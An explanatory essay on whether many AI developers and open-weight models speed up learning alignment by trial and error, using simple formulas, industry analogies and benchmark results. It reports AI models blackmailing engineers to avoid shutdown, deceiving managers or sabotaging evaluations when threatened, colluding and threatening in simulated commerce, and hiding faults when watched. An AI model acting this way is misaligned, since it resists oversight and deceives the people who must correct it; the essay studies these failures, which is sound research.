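# Do many AI developers and open-weight models multiply the chances to learn alignment by trial and error?

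## What a learning cycle is and why their number matters

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its makers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Engineers have no theory they could use to work out in advance how to train such a system. So researchers mostly learn alignment the way people have learned most engineering, by building something, seeing how it fails, correcting it, and building the next one.

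A learning cycle is one round of that process, in which someone trains or modifies a model, observes a failure, finds its cause, changes something, and checks the change on a later model. How much the method can achieve depends on how many cycles are completed before AI becomes transformative, meaning powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. After that, a serious fault may do irreversible damage.

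Several companies now train models of roughly similar strength. Others release their models for download, and academics and government institutes study both kinds. Together, these groups could run many times more learning cycles than a single developer could, or they could each learn the same few lessons separately and not share them.

### How a model gets its behaviour

Most of these AI systems are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses huge amounts of ordinary text. After pretraining, a model can imitate many kinds of writer but has no settled way of behaving.

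Post-training is everything that comes after, and it turns the imitator into an assistant that answers questions, refuses some requests and uses tools. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from the company that makes the Claude models, warns that some of this later training probably has "surprising unintended consequences". Post-training includes showing the model examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored highly. The grader may be a person, another AI model, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. When the scores come from people's judgements of which answer looks better, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Careless grading is a common source of trouble, because the model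 learns whatever the grader rewards, including behaviour nobody meant to reward.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the rationale in *An Alien Mind*: if training scores only the outcome and not the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of it.

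### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a company trains an assistant to clean up spreadsheets, using reinforcement learning with a grader that checks whether the totals agree. Testers then find that when the totals don't agree, the assistant sometimes deletes the rows that cause the mismatch. Researchers read its chains of thought, review the training tasks, and discover that the grader never checked individual rows. They add that check and include training examples in which the assistant reports the mismatch instead of deleting rows. Months later they train the next model with the new grader and run the old tests on it, along with some new ones. If that model leaves the rows alone, the company has learned something. If it hides the rows instead of deleting them, the diagnosis was incomplete and another cycle begins.

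A busy team will be most tempted to skimp on checking the fix on a later model. This check matters because a fix that works on the model where the fault appeared may only have taught that model to pass that test. Diagnosis isn't easy either. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them and become harder to interpret as the systems grow more capable.

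Anthropic's work on one alignment problem gives an idea of how long a learning cycle takes. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4 was the first family of models that the company assessed for alignment during training. One problem that surfaced was "agentic misalignment", in which a model in a fictional dilemma would take drastic action, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company added new training examples, new reinforcement-learning prompts and new data for the grader, and that the behaviour fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Claude 4 models came out on 22 May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and Opus 4.5 on 24 November, so one cycle took about four months and the next about two.

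Many useful experiments are much quicker than this because they need no new model. A researcher can give an existing model a little extra post-training and measure the result, often within days. For example, researchers can build a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a known flaw so that they can study it. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, values model organisms as a testing ground for iteration because researchers who put the flaw there can tell whether a remedy has removed it. People may not be the limiting factor for much longer. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic had AI agents devise post-training to reduce common failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the agents' methods outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers.

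Quick experiments can't replace the slow cycles, though. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, as Anthropic argued in 2023, and some safety methods don't work on small models. Researchers also have to train bigger models to see how a method's effects change with size. A thousand quick experiments can run at the same time, but each developer has to run its slow cycles one after another and completes only a few a year, so the two must be counted separately.

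### Who runs cycles

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train some of the most capable models. They can carry out all five steps at full scale. Their best models are closed, meaning that outsiders send text to the company's service and get text back, while the weights stay on the company's machines.

Makers of open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, publish the parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it, look inside it and retrain it. But they often keep the training data and code private, which makes it harder for outsiders to find the cause of a failure if it lies there.

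Outside researchers are academics, non-profits, government institutes and other companies that study a model without working for its developer. With a closed model, they can observe and report failures but have little means of finding the cause. Anthropic gave this as a reason for building its own large models, because interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all require more than sending a model questions. With an open-weight model, outsiders can also diagnose failures and change the model, though it is usually somewhat behind the best. They can test a developer's next closed model once it is on sale, but the developer decides whether it contains their fix.

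### The case for learning by iteration

Anthropic argued in 2023 that science and engineering rarely move fast without close contact with the thing under study. For AI safety, that contact comes from training and testing models. Anthropic said the range of possible systems, failures and remedies is too large to explore "from the armchair alone", and that someone who tries will probably focus on problems that never arise and overlook big ones that do. It concluded that methods for detecting and correcting failures will need repeated development, and that any plan is a short-term bet.

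Trial and error only works if lessons from the current model apply to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to picture artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, as arriving in a single jump. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Even so, it grants that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive". *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes the hopeful case that alignment methods need to carry over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to GPT-5.5, but that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't need to work on the far stronger GPT-5.4.

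The value of an additional cycle depends on how hard alignment is. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, so extra cycles add little. In its pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and extra cycles can at best produce the evidence for stopping. They matter most in between, where catastrophe is plausible and enough focused work would avert it. A run of successful cycles doesn't settle which scenario is real, because the most pessimistic ones might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

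There may not be time for many learning cycles. Leike and Pachocki both expect AI to take over more and more of AI research. Leike warns that capabilities might then improve much more rapidly, leaving little time to work out how to align systems far smarter than people. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) compares the work done so far with the time remaining, and its answer to whether the field will finish is "Very likely not". At Anthropic's 2025 pace of one slow cycle every two to four months, a developer with two years left would get six to twelve. With so few, it matters a good deal whether the developer can also learn from other people's cycles.

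### Do other people's cycles count?

Software developers have long had a strong intuition that many parallel attempts multiply the chances to learn. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, told programmers never to imagine that they could out-design "ruthless massively parallel trial-and-error with a feedback cycle" (quoted in Willison 2007). Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* lists multiple frontier models, and successive versions of each, among the reasons researchers can iterate instead of having to get alignment right the first time. The article also quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, who thinks that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK" because new models are expensive and improve smoothly, so no single one will give its owner, or itself, a decisive advantage over everyone else.

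On this view, several developers are better than one because they will try different data and graders, and so make different mistakes. When one makes a mistake publicly, the others can avoid it. Open-weight models let many more people run the quick experiments. The gain is large even if lessons transfer imperfectly. If a developer learns a fifth as much from a rival's cycle as from its own, five rivals double its rate of learning.

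The contrary view is that each team learns mostly alone. The companies are competitors, and the cause of a failure often lies in training details that they want to keep secret. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish its research on making models more capable. Publication may not be enough anyway. Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on that statement, asks whether other labs would take any notice of published safety work, and why they would. Even a willingly shared lesson about one company's grader may be useless to a company that never used anything similar. If all this is right, ten developers who run ten cycles each learn only ten cycles' worth, not a hundred.

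### Wentworth's objection

A more radical doubt is whether the loop works for alignment at all. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) grants that trying things and fixing what breaks works well in most technical fields, and that if it also works for alignment, humanity probably survives. He concludes that the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones in which the loop fails for some reason, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those.

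Wentworth gives several ways for trial and error to fail. Capabilities might jump suddenly, so that the first system past the jump has to be right on the first try. A model might behave well in order to deceive its testers. Wentworth thinks less dramatic failures are more robust than these two familiar ones. For example, if a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages, the developers will soon stop reporting errors, and customers will be no better off. Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way, because it rewards what looks good to a human, which fixes some problems and makes the remaining ones harder to see.

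Trial and error can also miss a danger because nobody thinks to ask about it. An AI might design a cheap fusion generator that works, and its user might never ask whether the design could also be used to make a bomb. Feedback can also be slow. The harm from leaded petrol took decades to show and would not have appeared in a laboratory test. Finally, trial and error needs a measure of success. We can find out by experiment how to persuade a voter, but we have no quick way to measure whether we have helped that voter decide well.

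More teams help with some of these but not others. A tenth team might well ask about the bomb. But ten teams would have waited as long as one for the effects of lead, and if all ten use human approval as their grader, they may all push their problems into the same blind spots. If there is a sudden jump, only the cycles completed before it help.

Much also depends on what "first try" means. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will by default cause human extinction. Christiano agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but rejects the claim that nobody can learn from experiments and failures before it. He also concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. They could run many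 learning cycles on faults that annoy customers and few on the faults that matter most.

Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, argues that researchers can find faults and iterate as long as a person can read a record of what the model did and tell whether it was bad. Once people can no longer do this, researchers will have to "one-shot" alignment, meaning that they must settle on a training method they trust before they use it. Tests on model organisms would probably be the best evidence for that method. The early cycles would then be valuable for the confidence they give in the method, since nobody could reliably check the final model.

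A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* doubts that small steps offer much protection even before then. Capabilities could rise steadily while the danger stays near zero, version after version, until one ordinary upgrade produces a model that can fake its tests and tamper with its successors' training.

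## How to count cycles that run side by side

Even where trial and error works, adding up every developer's cycles overstates their shared experience. A lesson helps a team only if the team is about to train another model, can use the lesson, and didn't already know it. Three short formulas separate these conditions. They are rough, since one cycle can produce several lessons or none, but they show which quantities matter most.

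### Lessons that arrive in time

The count is for a single developer, because a lesson does its work where someone trains the next model:

*usable lessons = own lessons + transfer rate × rivals' lessons that arrive before a later cycle starts*

The transfer rate is the value of a lesson from someone else's cycle, as a fraction of the value of the same lesson from one's own. At a rate of 1, hearing about a rival's failure is as useful to a developer as having the failure itself, and at a rate of 0 hearing about it is no use.

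Suppose, for illustration, that five developers run six-month cycles for two years, all starting on the same day. Each completes four cycles, which makes 20 in all. But the fourth cycle ends at the deadline, so no later model can benefit from it. Each developer therefore has 3 usable lessons of its own and 12 from its four rivals. At a transfer rate of 1/3, those 12 count as 4, which gives the developer the equivalent of 7 lessons. That is more than double the 3 it would have learned alone, but far fewer than the 20 cycles completed.

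Now suppose that rivals' lessons arrive nine months late. A rival's first cycle ends in month 6, so its lesson arrives in month 15, in time for the cycle that starts in month 18. The lesson from its second cycle arrives in month 21, after the last cycle has started. Only one lesson from each rival arrives in time, so the total falls to 3 + 4/3, or about 4.3.

Delay does its damage in steps, because a lesson that just misses the start of one cycle has to wait for the next:

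| Delay before rivals' lessons arrive | Rivals' lessons in time | Total, in own-lesson equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 7.0 |
| Up to 6 months | 8 | 5.7 |
| Over 6 and up to 12 months | 4 | 4.3 |
| Over 12 months | 0 | 3.0 |

Real steps would be less abrupt, since developers don't all start on the same day and can sometimes work a late lesson into post-training. Even so, with a two-year deadline, findings that a company publishes after a bit more than a year would be of little or no use to other developers.

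### Lessons that overlap

The 12 lessons from rivals may not be 12 different lessons. Suppose all five developers use a grader that never checks the individual rows of a spreadsheet, as in the earlier example. Then five models delete rows, and five teams discover the same thing. The effective number of developers is how many fully independent developers would give as much information as the actual, partly similar ones. For N similar developers,

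*effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between what their cycles reveal. It is 0 if one developer's results give no hint of another's, and 1 if they give them away completely.

Suppose each developer estimates the same quantity, such as how often a training method produces a deceptive model, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of N estimates has variance σ²/N. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the shared part doesn't cancel, and the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Setting this equal to σ²/n and solving for n gives the formula for the effective number.

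With ρ = 0.5, five developers provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Ten would provide as much as 1.8, and the total would stay below 2 however many there were, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows. A sixth developer of the same kind would therefore add very little. Making the existing five less alike would help much more, since at ρ = 0.1 they would provide as much information as 3.6 independent developers.

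Overlap also changes the first count. If five developers inform like 1.7, the four rivals together add about two thirds of a developer's worth of news, which comes to 2 lessons instead of 12. At a transfer rate of 1/3 these are worth about 0.7, and the total drops from 7 to 3.7, even with no delay. (Here the transfer rate has to refer to lessons the developer didn't already have. Otherwise the overlap counts twice.)

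The formula suits estimation better than search. When several teams hunt for a rare fault, one discovery is enough, so the relevant number is the chance that at least one team finds it. Correlation lowers that chance too, because teams with the same tests miss the same faults. Repetition is still useful for confirming that a fix works, because a single success may be luck but success at five companies probably isn't.

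### Serial depth

Some lessons only become available after earlier ones. In the spreadsheet example, the model that hides rows appears only after someone has trained it not to delete them. A thousand teams studying the deletions could not study the hiding, because no model does it yet. Serial depth is the number of cycles that can follow one another, each using the last one's lesson, before a deadline:

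*serial depth = time available ÷ cycle length*

In the example, 24 months divided by 6 months per cycle gives a depth of 4, whether there are five developers or fifty. Passing the work from company to company wouldn't help either, because four cycles that depend on one another take two years no matter who runs them. Extra developers can even reduce the depth if their rivalry brings the deadline closer.

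Shorter cycles do increase it. A lone developer that cut its cycle to three months would complete eight cycles in two years and have 7 usable lessons of its own, each of which could build on the one before. The worked example also totals 7, but only 3 of those lessons were the developer's own, and its rivals' lessons counted as another 4.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) applies the same distinction to a future in which AI systems do the research. A manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one idea. Experiments also have serial depth, because some computations have to wait for earlier ones. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each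 one shorter.

Trammell's example is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting engineers run tests in parallel that they now run one after another. Model organisms can serve a similar purpose in alignment. If researchers can deliberately build a model that hides rows, they can study that behavior before any real product shows it, provided they think of the behavior in advance and the artificial version resembles the real one.

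Trammell thinks that how much research can run in parallel is an important empirical question that researchers have barely studied. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and seeing when the extra agents begin to duplicate work. He expects duplication to be a severe limitation for now, because copies of one model share the same biases.

### Similar models and dissimilar ones

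The transfer rate and the correlation both rise as developers' models become more alike. When two models are similar, a lesson from one is easier to use on the other, but the other developer has probably learned it already.

Suppose a rival also trains its spreadsheet assistant against a check on the totals. Its fix will work for every company that uses such a check, but those companies will all have found the deleted rows themselves. Another company has people vote on which spreadsheet looks better, and its assistant learns to make wrong figures look tidy. Nobody else has seen that failure, but the fix is to give the voters better instructions, which doesn't help companies that train without voters.

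Neither extreme is best in the calculation below, which again uses illustrative inputs. There are still five developers with three timely lessons each, and no delay.

| How the developers compare | Correlation ρ | Transfer rate | New lessons from rivals | Total, in own-lesson equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copies | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Partly alike | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Almost nothing in common | 0.05 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 4.0 |
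| Alike in structure, different in training | 0.1 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 7.6 |

The last row is the hopeful case. Models can be alike in several ways, and the similarities that let a fix carry over from one model to another may not be the ones that make them fail in the same way. If companies build models in much the same way but train them on different data with different graders, the models' failures might differ while tools and fixes still carry over. But models could also share their most serious failures, because every company rewards what looks good to people, and still differ in the details that a fix depends on, in which case more developers would add hardly anything.

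### Soares on serial time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on the theory of alignment, thinks serial depth is the main constraint. In *A note about differential technological development*, he supposes that aligning a human-level general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year chunks, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks that can run side by side but take 25 years each, however many people help. If such an AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Work that brings it two years closer would leave too little time for the 25-year chunks, even if it also completed all 900 parallel years.

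Soares is arguing against researchers who make AI more capable and defend this by saying that their work helps alignment even more. His argument also bears on the value of extra developers. He considers observing how current models behave to be among the most parallel kinds of work, because many people can do it at once, and work that needs new concepts to be the most serial. In the worst case, the serial work has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory and are young enough to see the problem afresh. If he is right, more companies and more downloadable models mostly speed up work that wasn't delaying alignment.

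He also argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. He sees each strong newcomer set off in a new direction instead. John Wentworth's research doesn't speed up Paul Christiano's or Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and neither of those speeds up the other. Good assistants and a few like-minded colleagues might double one leader's pace. But if every direction led to a solution after 30 years, a hundred leaders would still need 30 years. Soares grants that real paths differ in length, so extra people shorten the expected wait a little. In the formulas, these researchers have a correlation and a transfer rate that are both near zero.

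One reader of *A note about differential technological development* objected that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which may be unusually serial, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal when many people join in, as it has in wartime. Another reader replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle, but that a huge number of engineers could work on it in parallel once somebody invents the framework. This is probably the main disagreement. People who think companies already do useful alignment engineering when they find and fix faults will value extra cycles much more than people who think the framework is still missing.

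A further objection is that alignment may not need a complete theory. A "craft" of alignment, good enough for AI of roughly human ability, would let researchers use those systems to work out how to align the next ones. That depends on capabilities rising slowly enough for the craft to stay ahead. Another reader doubts that researchers know which serial problems to work on. They may find out only from the results of parallel work, which would weaken the case for doing the serial work first. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* accepts Soares's premise and asks for techniques to get around it.

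The 25-year chunks are an assumption based on the length of human careers. AI systems that can do theory might shorten them a lot, although experiments that depend on one another would still have to run in sequence. The claim about stacking also seems weaker for companies than for theorists, because an engineer can repair a grader after reading a rival's report without sharing the rival's intuitions about how minds work.

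### Nelson on parallel prototypes

Researchers who can't speed one another up may still be useful, because trying more directions improves the odds when nobody knows which one is right. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, the economist Richard Nelson (1959) examines when such parallel efforts are worthwhile, using the US Air Force as his case. He recommends them most clearly when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, when it is very uncertain which design is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

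*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through a numerical example that Nelson gave in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor one, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one.

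| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype is worth more than it costs because it raises the chance of at least one good design from 40% to 64%. When Nelson added a charge of $1 million for each month of delay, three prototypes at once was the best option.

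Scherer objects that Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single attempt, and ignored the option of building one, testing it, and starting again if it is poor. Working in series like this is the cheapest strategy and also the slowest. So parallel work mainly saves time, and it is worth more when success is more valuable. Scherer also finds that learning between projects strengthens the case for working in series when finishing one project improves the chances of the next, and the case for parallel work when teams can learn from each other while all the projects are running. An AI developer learns in series from its own cycles and in parallel from its rivals.

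Nelson's figures assume that the prototypes succeed or fail independently. If their outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one good design would be 52% instead of 64%. The pair would cost $94 million and take about 54 months on average. The second prototype would still save time but would no longer pay for itself, so correlation removes much of the gain here too.

The best-known real case is the atomic bomb. In 1942, American officials backed five methods of producing the material for it, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. Scherer notes that the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the front-runners in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and officials cancelled its production plant within a year. If they had backed only the centrifuge, they would have lost a lot of time. The analogy with alignment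 is weakest when it comes to choosing among the methods. The Air Force in Nelson's example finds out for certain after 20 months whether a design is good, whereas a developer with five alignment methods may have no reliable way to tell which is best.

### What chip makers learned from one another

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimates something very close to the transfer rate for makers of the chips used as a computer's working memory. It uses quarterly figures for 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips. When a chip is new, as much as 90% of the output can be faulty, and experience can bring this below 10%. Irwin and Klenow found that costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's experience doubled.

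Their measure of experience has the same form as the first formula above. It adds a firm's own cumulative output to a fraction of everyone else's, with the fraction estimated from the data. That fraction averaged 0.28 for rivals in the same country and 0.32 for rivals abroad, so a firm learned over three times as much from making one more chip as from a rival making one more. But the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so rivals' experience contributed more in total. The argument for having many AI developers is similar, in that a developer learns much less from each rival's lesson than from its own, but rivals provide enough lessons to matter.

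The figure of about 0.3 is uncertain. Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, using a model of how the firms competed. Changing their assumption about how strongly demand responds to price moves the fraction between about 0.2 and 0.4. They also can't tell whether the knowledge spread through joint ventures, engineers changing jobs, or engineers talking to each other. A firm may learn little from a rival's output either because it can't use the lessons or because it already knows them. The formulas separate these two reasons, but the fraction combines them.

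Lessons carried over poorly from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful benefit from experience with the previous generation in only two cases out of seven. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms without that experience entered the market successfully, while five others left. The worked example counts a developer's own 3 lessons at full value in its next cycle, but some of them will be worth very little if a new model differs from the last one as much as one chip generation differed from another.

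Knowledge can be hard to transfer even within one company. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that part of what engineers learn while developing a new process is specific to the place where they develop it, and that a firm loses this part when it moves the process elsewhere. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM's engineers on how they dealt with this problem. Plants in Germany and the United States regularly compared their sources of faulty chips in minute detail, and output improved at both. Rival AI companies don't usually give each other that kind of access.

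### Standard reactors and varied ones

Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, compared how well nuclear plants ran in the United States and France as operators gained experience. American utilities had bought several types of light-water reactor, while French designs were highly standardised. Sites with several reactors were also more common in France. Lester and McCabe conclude that the American arrangement caused a sizable loss of performance and that the French one helped.

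That favours similarity, at least for running plants. Operators of identical reactors can apply each other's lessons directly. The study is less informative about the drawback of similarity, which is that every plant with a standard design shares its flaws. It also can't fully separate the effect of standard designs from that of shared sites, where staff can learn from the reactor next door.

Copying a design doesn't guarantee learning, either. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* reports that, in 50 years of American construction data, later plants based on an existing design cost more to build than the first. This doesn't contradict Lester and McCabe, who studied how plants operated rather than what they cost to build. But it suggests that a shared design only creates an opportunity to learn, which other factors can easily outweigh.

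### Other people's accidents

Accidents may be a closer match for alignment failures than production costs are. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Peter Madsen's study of American coal mines, covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006, according to his university, BYU. After a fatal accident, the chance of another fell by about 85% at the same mine over the next two years, but by only 2.5 to 3% at any other mine in the country. An accident elsewhere therefore had about a thirtieth of the effect of one at the mine itself. Even a minor accident reduced the risk of a fatal one at the same mine by 7% for a year, which is more than a fatal accident elsewhere did.

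Other mines' accidents still mattered because there were so many of them. A typical mine would have a fatal accident only about once in 250 years, while the mines in the sample together had roughly 39 a year, so almost all the fatal accidents a mine could learn from happened at other mines.

The lessons also wore off, and about five years after a fatal accident a mine was as dangerous as it had been before. BYU reports Madsen's guess that the workers who remembered the accident had left, since 37% of the industry's workers changed jobs each year.

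Madsen's data can't show why the mines became safer, and learning may not be the whole reason. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* finds that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18 to 80%, while productivity fell by 11%. Mines would probably slow down if they were being more careful or expecting an inspection, but not necessarily if they had learned a better method.

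*My Accident or Yours* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025) found that American freight railways learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own between 1975 and 2001. Lessons from other companies reached them mainly through regulation and through independent agencies that investigated accidents and recommended changes. This result is much more favourable than the coal study's. It suggests that the transfer rate depends a lot on whether someone has the job of working out the lesson and passing it on, so the rate is partly a matter of policy.

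Two dissimilar failures can sometimes teach more than two similar ones, if the same team gets to examine both. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) covers accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose past errors had more varied causes generally went on to have fewer accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied errors force investigators to look past the obvious culprit, usually the pilot. An executive told them about an airline where a pilot took off without de-icing and, within the same year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers. The two accidents seemed unrelated until the airline saw that its staff were under pressure to depart on time. Varied errors mainly helped specialist airlines, though. Generalist airlines learned more from outside sources, including other airlines' experience.

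### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Chip makers learned from enormous numbers of nearly identical products, and the coal study covered hundreds of accidents. A frontier developer has only a few slow cycles, each on a model that differs from the last. An average transfer rate over millions of chips is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular lesson will help with a particular model.

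An AI developer can copy another developer's test, dataset or grader exactly and use it the same day, which a mine can't do with another mine's safety culture. For lessons that fit into a file, the transfer rate could be well above the one third that chip makers managed, if the company that has the file shares it.

Failures are also easier to recognise in the older industries, where a dead chip or a derailed train is unmistakable. An AI model, unlike a chip or a train, might behave better when it is being watched, so its developer can mistake a hidden fault for a fixed one. None of the three formulas accounts for such false lessons. If the developer shares one, a high transfer rate makes things worse, because other developers adopt a fix that hides the problem.

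Finally, these industries had time, and they could survive their mistakes. A chip maker gained from any fall in costs, and coal mining continued despite 938 fatal accidents. But alignment may have to be good enough by a certain date. If the problem takes 8 lessons to solve, a developer that has learned 7 by then is no safer than one that has learned 3.

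## Whether models from different developers fail in the same ways

The value of ρ depends on how similarly different developers' models fail. Some researchers give the same alignment tests to models from many companies, which is close to a direct test but allows only rough comparisons. Others count how often models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions with known answers. This gives actual values of ρ, but a wrong answer is much less worrying than sabotage. Overall, models from different developers seem prone to the same kinds of failure but differ enormously in how often they show them.

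### The same alignment tests on different models

Anthropic trained agentic misalignment out of its models during 2025, but other companies' models had the problem too. That year, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published a test for it. They ran the same few dilemmas on 16 models from several developers and found harmful behaviour in other developers' models as well as Anthropic's. The dilemmas were contrived, so for *AM-Bench* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues wrote 35 scenarios that were more realistic.

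In each scenario, a model works as an office assistant with two or three routine tasks. While reading its emails and files, it comes across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down or cut its access to data, and an opportunity to misbehave, such as by deceiving its managers or sabotaging an evaluation. Zhang and colleagues ran every scenario 25 times on ten models from five developers. They then repeated the runs without the threat, without the opportunity, and without either. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model misbehaved.

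| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6 | 14.1 | 35.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 2.3 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
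| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Zhang and colleagues stress that no two models share the same vulnerability profile, but the models also have a lot in common. Nine of the ten misbehaved in at least 4% of the full scenarios, and seven misbehaved most when they had both a threat and an opportunity. None misbehaved more than 1.3% of the time when they had neither. Safety teams at any of the five companies could have found this failure in their own models, although Claude Sonnet 4.6's team would have needed hundreds of runs to see it once.

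Another model, GPT-5 mini, scored the responses. A human expert who checked 105 of them mostly agreed with its scores (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Each combination of threat and industry has only one scenario, so the smaller differences between models may reflect the details of those scenarios.

How similar developers' models look also depends on when they are measured. OpenAI's rate fell from 12.5% to 4.2% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's fell from 7.0% to 0.2% between two versions of Sonnet. After one update, a company's model can resemble a competitor's model more than its own predecessor.

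Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, found the same thing in a very different test. Thirteen frontier models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, with no instructions about how to treat competitors. The models sent each other 2,583 emails, and 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. The rate for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, but the averages for the three big developers were close, at 15.2% for Anthropic, 11.9% for Google and 11.2% for OpenAI.

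The developers' averages have a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with about 10 for versions from the same developer. With only three to five models per developer, the averages would differ by around 5 points by chance alone, so there is no sign here that the developer matters. Some models sent only 21 emails, which makes their individual rates unreliable. If the pattern is real, though, a company may learn as much from a new version of its own model as from a competitor's model.

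A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Every model in the vending simulation, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent at least one misaligned email in at least half of its runs. Most of the misaligned emails from each of Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 explicitly proposed collusion.

Well-known tests also become less informative over time. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small rerun of the published blackmail and espionage scenarios, with 48 responses. Every model refused the espionage, and the blackmail scenario produced mainly hedged or unfinished answers. The models may have become safer, or they may have learned to recognise scenarios that are widely discussed online. In the second case, they would all pass for the same bad reason, so *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public scenarios.

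### One general tendency

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) studied how different kinds of misbehaviour correlate. They tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 conversations covering 37 behaviours, including flattery, deception, resistance to shutdown and protection of private data. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

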